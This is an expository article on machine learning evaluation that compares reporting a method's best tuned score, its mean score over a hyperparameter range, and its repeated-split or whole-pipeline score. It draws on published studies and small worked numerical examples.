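# Mean performance over hyperparameter ranges, tuned optima, and repeated data splits in machine learning evaluation

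## What a reported score measures

Machine learning researchers compare methods by training each one on the same data and scoring its predictions on examples held out of training, often as percentage accuracy. Almost every method has settings that researchers must choose before training, and the score can depend heavily on them. Researchers usually try several settings for each method and report the score of whichever did best. Some would rather report the average score over a stated range of settings. Others would report how the best score grows with the number of settings tried, or would spend the computing time on repeatedly training and testing the method on different random splits of the data. Two methods can rank in opposite orders depending on which of these results is reported, mostly because the results measure different things.

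### Settings, data and seeds

In supervised learning, the standard case, a program receives examples with known answers, such as patient records that state whether the patient has heart disease, and produces a rule for predicting the answer on new records. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) uses "model" only for the finished rule and calls the algorithm that finds it a "learner".

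Training adjusts the numbers in a model, called parameters, but does not change the settings called hyperparameters. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) describes hyperparameters as inputs to the learner and parameters as its output. Examples of hyperparameters include the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the parameters at each correction, the number of layers in a neural network, and the regularisation strength, which is the weight of the penalty that training places on complicated models. A configuration assigns a value to every hyperparameter of a method.

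Even simple methods have several hyperparameters. In *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) discuss a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) that Yogatama and colleagues used in 2015 to classify texts as positive or negative. It had seven hyperparameters, including whether to drop very common words and how many consecutive words to treat as a unit. With all seven tuned, it reached 91.56% accuracy on a dataset about Amazon electronics. Two convolutional neural networks, which were much more elaborate and the state of the art at the time, reached 91.58% and 92.22%. Tuning can also substantially improve a strong system. Automatic tuning raised the self-play win rate of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, from 50% to 66.5%.

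To choose a configuration fairly, researchers split the dataset into training data for fitting the learner, validation data for comparing configurations, and test data that they leave untouched until the end. They cannot use the training data to choose because, as Franceschi and colleagues point out, the regularisation strength that minimises the training objective is always the smallest one available. They should not use the validation score as the final score either, because the winning configuration may have done well partly by luck. Bischl and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that guesses at random between two equally common classes, so its true error rate is 0.5 under every configuration. The more configurations a researcher tries, the more likely one is to guess well on the validation data. Tuning then selects that configuration, whose validation error is below 0.5. Selection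 bias is the amount by which a score overstates true performance because it was used to choose the winner.

Three ways of searching for a good configuration are common:

- Grid search tries every combination of a few preset values for each hyperparameter.
- Random search draws configurations from a probability distribution. It often beats the grid when only some hyperparameters matter: if one of two hyperparameters has no effect, a grid of nine points tests three values of the other, while nine random draws test nine.
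- Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and uses it to pick the next configuration to try.

Whatever technique they use, researchers must choose a range, the set of configurations the study allows for a method. For random search, they must also choose a search distribution, the probabilities of drawing different configurations from that range. The tuning budget is the number of configurations they try before choosing one.

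Training itself involves chance. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) list several sources of this chance, including the initial values of the parameters, the order in which training visits the examples, random alterations of the examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. A number called the seed fixes all such choices, so the same configuration on the same data can score differently under another seed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The experiment trained 1,000 copies of one learner, DQN, on a toy task called Mountain Car and changed only the seeds. The mean final score of about −425 was an accurate average but a poor description of almost any single run. A copy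 picked at random would most likely score around −450, and some copies scored around −250.

### One model, or the procedure that made it

The statement "logistic regression does well on this problem" could be about a particular trained model or about logistic regression as a way of producing models. The two claims require different averages.

Take the particular model first, and write $\hat f$ for it. Let $P$ be the source of the data, and let $L(y, \hat f(x))$ be the loss when the model predicts $\hat f(x)$ and the true answer is $y$ (for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer). The error of the model is

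$$R(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(y,\hat f(x))\big].$$

The model stays fixed here and only the new examples vary. A test set estimates this directly: count the mistakes and divide.

For the procedure, the model has to vary too. A learner with configuration $\lambda$, given a training set $D$ of $n$ examples and a seed $\xi$, produces a model $\hat f_{\lambda,D,\xi}$. Its expected generalisation error is

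$$\mathrm{Err}(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{D,\xi}\big[R(\hat f_{\lambda,D,\xi})\big],$$

the average error over all the training sets of that size and all the seeds that it might have had. A lucky training set can give one model a low $R$ even though the learner's $\mathrm{Err}$ is mediocre.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish evaluating a trained model (EvaluateModel) from evaluating the algorithm that produces it (EvaluateAlg), and criticize papers for treating the two as interchangeable. An analyst about to put one model into use cares about that model's performance. A researcher who proposes a new learning algorithm is implicitly claiming that it will do well on other people's datasets, so the relevant number is its average performance over training sets, and a test of one trained model is weak evidence for the claim. Bates,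 Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, make the same distinction between practitioners and researchers. They also prove that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation tracks the average error over training sets more closely than the error of the particular model being evaluated.

### Three numbers a paper might print

Both errors above are defined for a given configuration. In practice, someone has to find that configuration, and papers differ in how they account for that search. From here on, we use scores, where higher is better. Let $s(\lambda)$ be the expected score of configuration $\lambda$, averaged over new examples, training sets and seeds.

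**The score of the best configuration.** A researcher tries configurations $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, keeps the one with the highest validation score, and reports its test score. *Show Your Work* (Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) describes this as current practice in language processing. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) calls it "tune-and-report"; in reinforcement learning, the researcher usually reruns the winner under several seeds and averages the results. The reported score measures how well the method did after a search for good settings. The reruns remove some of the noise from seeds, but they don't account for chance in the search itself, which might have ended on a different winner. Jordan and colleagues object that the usual error bars leave this out.

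**The mean over the range.** With $q$ for the search distribution, this is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim q}\big[s(\lambda)\big],$$

the expected score of a configuration drawn from $q$. It answers the question of somebody who has to pick a setting from that distribution and train once, with no chance to compare alternatives. Jordan and colleagues get there by asking which learners do well across many tasks with little or no tuning for each. They require a "complete" definition of every learner, one that leaves the user nothing to set, and they complete existing learners by attaching a distribution from which to draw the hyperparameters. Some draws turn out badly. On their view those belong in the score, because they reflect the fact that nobody yet knows how to set the learner automatically. As with the average over seeds, the mean over the range need not be the score of any configuration that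 exists.

**The expected score of the whole pipeline.** Tuning can also count as part of the method. A dataset goes in, a search runs, and one trained model comes out. Bischl and colleagues call such a bundle a "self-tuning" learner. Bouthillier and colleagues write its expected error as an average of the same kind as $\mathrm{Err}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D,\xi}\big[R\big(\mathrm{Opt}(D,\mathrm{HOpt}(D))\big)\big].$$

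$\mathrm{HOpt}$ is the search, which returns a configuration, and $\mathrm{Opt}$ trains a model with it. $D$ now includes the validation data, and $\xi$ covers the random choices of both the search and training. With a score in place of the error, this quantity is relevant to someone who plans to run the same search, with the same budget, on fresh data of the same kind. The search may pick a different configuration each time, which is not a defect. Bischl and colleagues treat the chosen configurations as temporary objects, used only to estimate how well the self-tuning learner performs.

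The test score of the best configuration from one search on one dataset is a single observation of the pipeline's score. Averaging many such observations would estimate the pipeline's expected score, but each one requires another full search. To measure how much chance in the search alone contributes to variation in the score, Bouthillier and colleagues ran each tuning technique 20 times with a budget of 200 configurations. That meant up to 4,000 trainings per technique on each task, more than most research groups could do routinely.

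The mean over the range is also a pipeline score, for a pipeline with a tuning budget of one, which draws a single configuration and keeps it. Card and colleagues note the same about their own measure, the expected best validation score after $n$ random draws, which equals the mean at $n = 1$ (its values as $n$ increases form a tuning curve). So the disagreement between reporting the best and reporting the mean is partly about how much tuning to assume. Jordan and colleagues allow for tuning by letting a learner include its own tuner, provided that all the tuning happens within the same fixed amount of time and carries nothing over from one trial to the next.

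### Two methods with five configurations each

A small made-up example shows how these quantities differ. Methods A and B each have five configurations, all equally likely under the search distribution. For now, we assume every score is exact, with no noise from seeds or small test sets.

| Method | Scores of the five configurations | Best | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 70, 75, 78, 90 | 90 | 74.6 |
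| B | 80, 81, 82, 83, 84 | 84 | 82.0 |

A is ahead by 6 points when a paper reports the best configuration, but B is ahead by 7.4 when it reports the mean over the range. Both results are correct and come from the same ten numbers.

A pipeline's score depends on its search budget. If the search tries all five configurations and keeps the best, A scores 90 and B scores 84. If it tries one at random, the expected scores are the two means. The means don't show how often A beats B on a single draw. Four of A's five configurations score below B's worst, so someone who draws one configuration of each method at random finds A ahead only when they draw the 90, one time in five. Someone who can try all five has no reason to care about A's 60, because that configuration wastes only one training run and is never used.

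The table is not enough to determine whether A or B is the better method, because it omits how many configurations a user could try and how the five settings of A were chosen. A competent user might never have tried the setting that scores 60, for example. With real data, the 90 could also be partly due to luck.

In real comparisons, the best score and the mean score can rank two models differently. Card and colleagues drew 50 random hyperparameter configurations each for logistic regression and a convolutional neural network, on a task of sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. The network had the higher best validation accuracy, so it wins under the usual practice of comparing best scores, but logistic regression had the higher mean accuracy.

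## The case for reporting the best configuration

Researchers usually compare best scores, and by that measure the convolutional network scores higher in the film-review comparison. One argument for reporting the best score is that people who want to classify reviews will also tune their models, so they won't get the average performance of all fifty configurations. If they tune about as much as the researchers did, the tuned score is the closest available estimate of the performance they will get.

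Low scores within a hyperparameter range are also weak evidence about a method if nobody would use the settings that produced them. A learning rate a thousand times too large can make a good network perform badly, but a user will notice this after one run and change it. An average that includes that run counts an avoidable mistake against the method.

Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, tried 100 configurations of each of four optimisers (algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training) on nine tasks, including translation and speech recognition. They scored each run by dividing the task's time budget by the time the run took to reach a target quality, so higher scores mean faster training. Runs that would have needed more than twice the budget scored zero. With the best configuration for each task, Muon, a recent optimiser,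 averaged 1.97 and another optimiser, DiLoCo, averaged 1.28. Muon's median configuration averaged only 0.06 across the tasks, against 0.43 for DiLoCo's, but Muon is still the better choice for someone who can run 100 trials per task.

Muon scored well ahead of NAdamW, a more conventional optimiser, when each was tuned separately for each task (1.97 to 1.51). But NAdamW is the better choice for someone who needs one configuration for all nine tasks, since its best such configuration scored 0.99 and Muon's scored 0.93. A claim about the "best configuration" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the configuration is best for.

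### Scientific, nuisance and fixed hyperparameters

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of the company's Deep Learning Tuning Playbook, turns the argument for tuned scores into a procedure. It divides the hyperparameters in an experiment into three groups:

- Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the researcher wants to measure.
- Nuisance hyperparameters are those the researcher has to optimise in order to compare the scientific ones fairly.
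- Fixed hyperparameters keep the same value throughout, so the conclusions may not hold for other values.

The grouping depends on the question. If a researcher wants to know whether extra layers reduce a network's validation error, the number of layers is scientific. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter, because the best learning rate generally depends on the architecture. Some made-up accuracy scores show what happens if the researcher ignores this:

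| Learning rate | Five layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 78 | 83 |

Let $s(a,b)$ be the score when the scientific hyperparameter (here the number of layers) is $a$ and the nuisance hyperparameter (the learning rate) is $b$. Comparing $s(a, 0.1)$, with the learning rate fixed at 0.1, favors five layers over six by 40 points. Comparing the average over learning rates, $\mathbb{E}_b[s(a,b)]$, still favors five layers, by 79 to 61.5. Google recommends comparing the best trial for each number of layers, $\max_b s(a,b)$, which favors six layers by 83 to 80.

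Taking the maximum is reasonable because a user gives up nothing by choosing the better learning rate. Google points out that there is no prior reason to prefer one value of an optimiser's hyperparameters to another, and that these values don't usually affect how much computation is needed. The number of layers does affect the computation needed to train and run a network, which is why Google usually treats it as a scientific or fixed hyperparameter. A user might sensibly accept a slightly lower score for a smaller network.

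Reporting the best score also lets researchers search widely. Google advises them to vary nuisance hyperparameters over as wide a range as their resources allow, so that it is more likely to include a good value for every method compared. Some of the extra trials will fail badly. Suppose the researcher in the example adds a learning rate of 1, at which both networks score 10. The averages drop to 56 and 44.3, while the best scores stay at 80 and 83. A researcher who reported averages would have a reason to keep the range narrow, at the risk of missing the settings that suit one of the methods.

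The procedure has weaknesses, several of which Google acknowledges. With a limited budget, each additional nuisance hyperparameter makes the search more likely to miss good values for one of the methods and lead to the wrong choice between them. Google also suggests rerunning the best trial several times before adopting a change, but this doesn't account for chance in the search.

The best trial may also win for a bad reason. If a large network overfits, meaning that it learns accidents of its training data, a learning rate too small to train it properly may raise its validation score by limiting the overfitting. The researcher would then be comparing a well-trained small network with a poorly trained large one. Google recommends inspecting the training curves of the best trials, adding proper regularisation where they show overfitting, and rerunning the comparison.

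Google wrote this advice for people who ultimately want to deploy a useful model. For researchers who publish a new method, the argument for reporting the best configuration holds only if the method's users will tune it too.

### How default settings distort comparisons

Researchers can't avoid the problem by leaving every method at its default settings. A default is also a chosen configuration, and it may suit one method much better than another. *On the Use of Default Parameter Settings in the Empirical Evaluation* (Bagnall and Cawley, 2017) demonstrates this with two versions of the support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary with a wide margin between classes. The boundary is flat with a linear kernel but can curve with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. The RBF version can approximate the linear one if its hyperparameters are right, so in principle it should do at least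 as well.

They used the implementation in WEKA, a popular software package, on 121 datasets, and averaged accuracy over 30 random train-test splits of each. With WEKA's defaults, the linear version beat the RBF version on 101 datasets, tied on 8 and lost on 12, with a mean lead of more than 12 percentage points. Even a classifier that copies the answer of the most similar training example beat the default RBF version on 82 datasets.

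Bagnall and Cawley then tuned both versions by ten-fold cross-validation within the training data (validating on each tenth in turn after training on the other nine). The RBF version now won on 77 datasets and was 2.8 points more accurate on average. Tuning had raised its mean accuracy by 16.5 points and the linear version's by only 1.8.

The tuning search tried 625 combinations of the RBF version's two hyperparameters and only 25 settings for the linear version. Bagnall and Cawley acknowledge that this favours RBF, though a larger search also has more opportunity to overfit the validation data, as they point out. The final 2.8-point lead therefore doesn't reliably show which version is better. But a 16.5-point gain from tuning is hard to explain unless the defaults were very bad, and the original 101–12 result mostly reflected WEKA's defaults.

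The same experiment suggests why a mean over the range could mislead. For the RBF version, tuning mostly selected high values of one hyperparameter and moderate values of the other, so an equal-weight average over all 625 combinations would largely reflect settings that tuning rarely picked. More generally, if one method includes another as a special case, a thorough search should find a best score at least as high for the more flexible method. Its mean can easily be lower, because the extra flexibility adds bad configurations as well as good ones.

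Poor defaults can also lead researchers to overlook a good method for years. Rotation forest combines many decision trees, each trained on a transformed version of the data, and its usual default was only 10 trees. It ranked 15th in an earlier comparison of 179 classifiers. Bagnall and Cawley attribute most of its neglect to the default. When they tuned the number of trees, rotation forest beat the tuned RBF support vector machine on 75 datasets and lost on 35, though its mean lead was only 1.2 points.

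In another comparison, logistic regression beat the default RBF support vector machine and roughly matched the default random forest, another classifier made of decision trees. After tuning, the support vector machine and the random forest both beat logistic regression. The comparison doesn't fully follow the principle it supports, because Bagnall and Cawley tuned these two newer methods but not logistic regression.

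These results are strong evidence against comparing methods at their defaults, but weaker evidence against reporting a mean over a stated range, which Bagnall and Cawley did not test.

### What counts as equal tuning

A tuned score can mislead just as badly if only one method is tuned. In *The role of hyperparameters in machine learning models*, Arnold, Biedebach and colleagues trained four classifiers to detect tweets about electoral violence. They scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On tweets from Venezuela, a tuned naive Bayes classifier (a very simple method) scored 0.308, compared with 0.237 for the default random forest and 0.080 for the default support vector machine. An author who tuned only naive Bayes could have published it as an improvement on both, but tuning raised the random forest to 0.479 and the support vector machine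 to 0.465.

Tuning did not always help. On tweets from the Philippines, the random forest's score fell from 0.400 with default settings to 0.160 after tuning. The configuration that scores best on validation data can do worse than the default on test data.

Unequal tuning is still a problem in language model research, where many papers claim that a new optimiser trains 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that several of these papers had compared against a weakly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in the recipe those papers used made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as many of the claimed improvements.

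Wen and colleagues then tuned eleven optimisers, including AdamW, by adjusting one hyperparameter at a time until no further change helped. No other optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were about 1.1 times as fast. They extrapolated the settings for that size from smaller models because the full search would have taken too much compute.

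Giving every method the same settings is less fair than tuning each one, because their best settings can differ. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) was about 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, notes that a tuned new optimiser has an unfair advantage over AdamW with default settings, while a new optimiser run with AdamW's settings may be at an unfair disadvantage. Tuning can also affect broader conclusions. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025) revisits a study of which dataset properties best explain the differences between models and reports that its findings do not hold under better tuning.

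The meaning of "equal" is less clear. One option is an equal number of trials. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes a track of this kind in AlgoPerf, the benchmark behind the Muon results. Entrants submit an optimiser with a search space, every entry gets the same modest number of trials, and only the fastest configuration on each task counts. But equal trials favour methods with few hyperparameters. In the comparison by Kasimbeg and colleagues, DiLoCo had four to tune, while another optimiser, AdEMAMix, had seven. They call this a confounding factor but consider it unavoidable in practice, since a user with a finite budget faces the same problem.

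Wen and colleagues tune until nothing improves, which removes most of that handicap. But their results reflect far more computing power than most users have. Neither approach corrects for differences in expertise, and Bagnall and Cawley warn that evaluations favour the methods a researcher knows best.

AlgoPerf has a second track for people who can't tune, in which an optimiser must set its own hyperparameters during the timed run. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that five of the first competition's entries beat the baseline in the tuned track, but only the winner was competitive in the self-tuning track. For now, most users of these methods have to tune them, which supports reporting tuned scores, although those scores leave out the effort of tuning.

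### What papers disclose

Readers can judge whether a comparison was fair only if they know how the models were tuned. *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* (Bouthillier and Varoquaux, 2020) asked authors at the two conferences how they had run their experiments. About 36% responded for NeurIPS and 49% for ICLR. In Varoquaux's summary, the vast majority of those with experiments had tuned their models, and most had tuned the baselines as well. Almost half of those who tuned did so by hand. They typically had three to five hyperparameters and trained fewer than 50 models to explore them. A grid with three values for each of four hyperparameters needs 81 models, so many published "best" configurations were probably the best of a fairly sparse search.

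Those were authors' own accounts of their work, and their published papers may report less of it. Arnold and colleagues checked 64 papers that used machine learning in three political science journals between January 2016 and October 2021. Only 13 both gave the final hyperparameter values and described the tuning. Another 15 gave only the values, 2 described only the tuning, and 34 did neither.

These counts are now history, but two audits from 2026 suggest that reporting is still poor in neighbouring fields:

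- Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, read 168 conference papers from 2016 to 2025 on algorithms that search for solutions by methods such as simulated evolution. Authors reported the ranges of their settings far less reliably than their aggregate results, and only 25 papers used automated tuning. Completeness of reporting did not differ significantly between years.
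- Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, sampled 101 papers from 2019 to 2023. Only 19 linked to their code, and 42 met fewer than half of 27 criteria for reproducibility. Just two of the criteria concern hyperparameters, so this says more about reporting in general than about tuning.

Missing details also create work for anyone who wants to build on a result. *Through the Static*, a 2025 study of programs that classify malware from images, describes an attempt to rebuild published models. It reports that crucial details were often missing or ambiguous, which leaves researchers to infer or retune many of the hyperparameters themselves.

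None of this shows that the best score is the wrong statistic. Arnold and colleagues note that a paper can be correct without reporting its hyperparameters, or wrong despite reporting everything. Fuller reporting is a straightforward remedy for much of the problem. A reproducibility checklist hosted by McGill University covers the range of hyperparameters, the method of choosing among them, the final values and the exact number of runs. With that information, a reader could at least see whether one method had 500 trials and its rival had 20. A mean needs the same disclosure, arguably even more, because readers can't interpret it without knowing the range, whereas they can rerun a published best configuration without that information.

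Reporting the best score has other faults that full disclosure wouldn't fix. The score doesn't show how hard the best configuration was to find, and it suffers from selection bias when researchers report it on the data they used to choose that configuration. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, list widely used work that does this, including the language model RoBERTa, whose developers kept the version with the highest validation accuracy and reported its score on the same validation data. Fregonara and colleagues want researchers who tune this way to say so. This would make comparisons between such papers easier to interpret, but each score would still be biased.

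## The case for reporting the mean over a range

Researchers who introduce a method usually want to make a general claim, such as that transformers recognise speech better than recurrent networks. But they can only test trained models, and to train one they must also choose an optimiser, a learning rate, a model size and other settings that aren't part of the claim. A claim about a method shouldn't depend on one lucky choice of these settings, and reporting the mean over reasonable choices makes it depend much less on any one of them.

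### Averaging over nuisance parameters

Amateur Hour's *Evaluation in Deep Learning* (2022), a researcher's blog post, calls the unmentioned settings nuisance parameters and argues that they matter in practice. While one person works on a model's architecture, a colleague may be changing its loss function. A better architecture is of little use if the improvement disappears when they combine their work.

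Google recommends optimising such settings before comparing methods. Averaging over them instead shows which method does better for someone who doesn't know good values. With $a$ now standing for the whole method, $b$ for its nuisance hyperparameters and $q$ for the search distribution, the mean over a finite range is

$$M(a)=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim q}\big[s(a,b)\big]=\sum_b q(b)\,s(a,b).$$

The mean weights each configuration by its probability. If a researcher runs 50 equally likely configurations and luck adds 10 points to one of them, the mean rises by 0.2 points, while the best score could rise by the full 10. However, $M(a)$ depends on the range and on $q$, and someone has to choose both.

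Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, repeats a study under every reasonable combination of the researcher's choices. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) proposes that machine learning papers do the same with hyperparameters and report all the results. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to a dispute over two optimisers, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. One paper found SGD better, but two replications eliminated its advantage on an image task by tuning epsilon, a hyperparameter of Adam that most people ignore. Bell and colleagues call the replications proofs by existence. A single configuration in which Adam wins can refute the claim that SGD always wins, but it provides little evidence about how the two compare in general.

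Bell and colleagues trained the same network on the same images with many combinations of learning rate and epsilon. Epsilon made almost no difference. SGD did better over a large middle region of learning rates, while Adam did better below about 0.001 and seemed to do better at the highest rates. Which optimiser had the higher mean would therefore depend on how much of the range lay in each region. The comparison also gave both optimisers the same learning rate each time, although they may need different ones. Bell and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimiser may matter little with a suitable learning rate. A reader given only the mean for each optimiser could not have learned this. They recommend exploring the range in scientific work and optimising more as a model gets closer to deployment.

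Means are also easier to check. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) object in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* that someone who reports a best score is only claiming that one instance of a model once reached it, which no number of much worse results can refute. If a paper gives a mean with a confidence interval and states the search distribution, a replication can show that the result is implausible.

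Best scores may also reward methods that rely too much on tuning. Jordan and colleagues imagine a reinforcement learning algorithm that treats every parameter of its policy (the rule by which it acts) as a hyperparameter. The algorithm learns nothing, but a long enough search could find an excellent policy and give it an excellent best score. Its mean score would be terrible because most policies are bad. Real cases are subtler. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) examined several variants of PPO, a popular algorithm, that rescale quantities during training. Their results suggest that some of the variants' performance gains may come from relying more on tuning.

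### What more runs do to the mean and the maximum

Suppose a researcher draws $n$ configurations independently from $q$ and trains each once. Let $\mu$ be the mean over the range and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single run's score. The average of the $n$ scores, $\bar Y_n$, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar Y_n]=\mu,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar Y_n)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The expected score doesn't depend on the number of runs, $n$. A laboratory that does 1,000 runs and a student who does 10 are estimating the same quantity, although the laboratory's estimate is more precise. The expected best score, however, rises with $n$. Bajgar and colleagues calculate that if scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean after 5 runs and 1.54 after 10.

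Method A from the earlier made-up example has five equally likely configurations, which score 60, 70, 75, 78 and 90. If a researcher draws from them at random, with repeats allowed, the results are:

| Number of draws | Expected average | Standard error of the average | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6 | 9.8 | 74.6 |
| 2 | 74.6 | 7.0 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 74.6 | 4.4 | 85.8 |
| 10 | 74.6 | 3.1 | 88.7 |

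Using the same method, a team with ten draws would on average report a best score almost nine points higher than a team with two.

Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019) showed this with real networks in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*. They repeatedly drew one set of 100 image classifiers and another of 1,000 from the same range. The larger set contained the lower minimum error in 90% of trials, so anyone comparing only the best scores would usually have judged it the better method. By chance alone, this would happen about 91% of the time, since the larger set holds 1,000 of the 1,100 networks. When the researchers compared the full distributions of errors in one such pair, a standard test found no significant difference.

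The mean also uses every run, while a researcher who reports the best score throws most of them away. To see how to spend the runs, split $\sigma^2$ into $\tau^2$, the variance between the expected scores of different configurations, and $\nu^2$, the average variance between seeds for one configuration. With $m$ configurations and $r$ seeds for each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\nu^2}{mr}.$$

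For a fixed total of $mr$ runs, this is smallest when $r=1$. If only the mean is of interest, it is therefore best to use a new configuration and seed for every run. Performance usually varies more across configurations than across seeds. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), this was true for 92% of the pairs of algorithm and dataset.

Jordan and colleagues' method works this way, so $T$ runs give $T$ independent samples of performance. They contrast it with an older procedure that averages over all $N$ rounds of a tuning process and repeats the process $T$ times, which takes $TN$ runs for $T$ samples.

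These advantages depend on drawing the configurations from $q$ and including failed runs in the average. A researcher who searched by Bayesian optimisation can't simply average the runs, because the search concentrates on promising settings and the average will usually be too high. If all the runs share one train-test split, testing more configurations won't reduce the error from that split. And $\sigma^2/n$ shrinks slowly, so method A needs about 100 draws to bring the standard error down to one point.

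### What a mean leaves out

The mean suits someone who must pick a setting without tuning. Jordan and colleagues mention cases where tuning is impractical because simulations are slow or unavailable, or because trying out a bad policy would be dangerous. Bajgar and colleagues would use the mean or median when training is extremely expensive or when a company must train a separate model for every customer. But for a model that a company trains once and uses for years, they prefer the expected best of several runs, because the company can discard the bad ones.

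The mean combines how well a method can do with how easy it is to set up. Ease alone would be a poor criterion. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) describes an imaginary optimiser that performs equally under every setting, so that any value is the best value, even if its performance is poor. Its mean would correctly be low. But two very different methods can have the same mean, as in this made-up case with ten configurations each:

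| Method | Scores | Mean | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | nine at 70, one at 100 | 73 | 70 | 100 |
| D | nine at 80, one at 10 | 73 | 80 | 80 |

C has a sharp peak and D has one crashed run. C is the better choice for anyone who can tune, while someone who can't would usually do better with D, at the risk of a crash one time in ten. The median favours D, but neither C's peak nor D's crash affects it. The 5th percentile reflects the crash, at 70 for C and 10 for D, and the 95th reflects the peak, at 100 for C and 80 for D.

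Crashes are a bigger problem for the mean when the score has no lower limit, because one run that diverges can dominate the mean or make it infinite. The median stays finite as long as fewer than half the runs fail. Researchers may also leave failures out. In another experiment, on how the number of examples per training step affects accuracy, Bell and colleagues ran 224 trials. Before the main analysis, they dropped 9 that failed to converge and 115 more that didn't reach 99% accuracy on the training data. That may be reasonable for studying generalisation in networks that fit their training data well, but an average of the remaining runs would not be the mean over the range.

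In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) re-examined R3F, a technique for fine-tuning language models, on summarising news articles. R3F's best run scored 44.72 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, and the baseline's best run scored 44.15. But R3F averaged only 41.06 over 30 runs covering every combination of three regularisation strengths, two types of noise and five seeds, well below the baseline's best run.

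Regularisation strength caused most of the variation from R3F's settings, and its largest value, 0.1, did worse. A user who knew to avoid that value would probably do much better than 41.06, but nobody could tell that from the mean. The comparison is also a little unfair, because Hagmann and colleagues varied R3F's hyperparameters but only the seed of the baseline. Still, R3F's inventors had set out to make fine-tuning less sensitive to such settings, so the drop counts against their claim to have done so. On a second dataset, of Reddit posts, averaging shrank R3F's small advantage but didn't reverse it.

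Researchers can avoid some of these problems by publishing the whole distribution. For each level of error, Radosavovic and colleagues plot the fraction of networks that fall below it. More than 80% of the ResNets in their range had an error under 8%, against about 15% of plainer networks without the ResNets' shortcut connections between layers. Users can see from the plot how good the best networks are and how likely a random draw is to find a good one. Ten networks gave a noisy curve, but 100 gave a reasonable approximation. Training 500 of these small networks took about 250 hours on a graphics processor, not much more than the 192 hours for a single standard network on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020) later used samples of 500 networks in the same way to decide which ranges of architectures to keep.

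Comparing distributions doesn't always show which range is better. Radosavovic and colleagues found that the curves for two of their ranges crossed, because one range had more very good networks and also more very bad ones. A researcher then has to decide which part of the distribution matters. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning*, for instance, averages only the top quarter of configurations. A mean over seeds can also mislead, as with the Mountain Car runs. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows another case, in which the scores cluster around two separate levels.

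The choice of statistic matters much more for some methods than for others. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026), on predicting which tumour mutations provoke an immune response, reports the validation scores of all 60 configurations it tried. For linear discriminant analysis, one of the two best methods, the five configurations scored between 0.719 and 0.733, so the best score and the mean are almost the same.

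*Tuning the Tuner* (2025) found the opposite for four optimisation algorithms that search for settings that make programs run faster. The best configuration of each algorithm scored on average about 95% higher than a typical one, and these configurations did about as well on problems that were not used in the tuning. Anyone can copy those configurations, so a mean would badly understate the performance users will get from these algorithms.

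### Earlier ways of averaging

The idea of using more than the winning run is not new. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, noticed that when several configurations have nearly equal validation errors, it isn't clear whose test error to report. They reported a weighted average instead. If configuration $i$ has test error $t_i$, the reported error is

$$\sum_i w_i t_i,\qquad w_i=P\big(Z_i<Z_j\ \text{for all}\ j\neq i\big),$$

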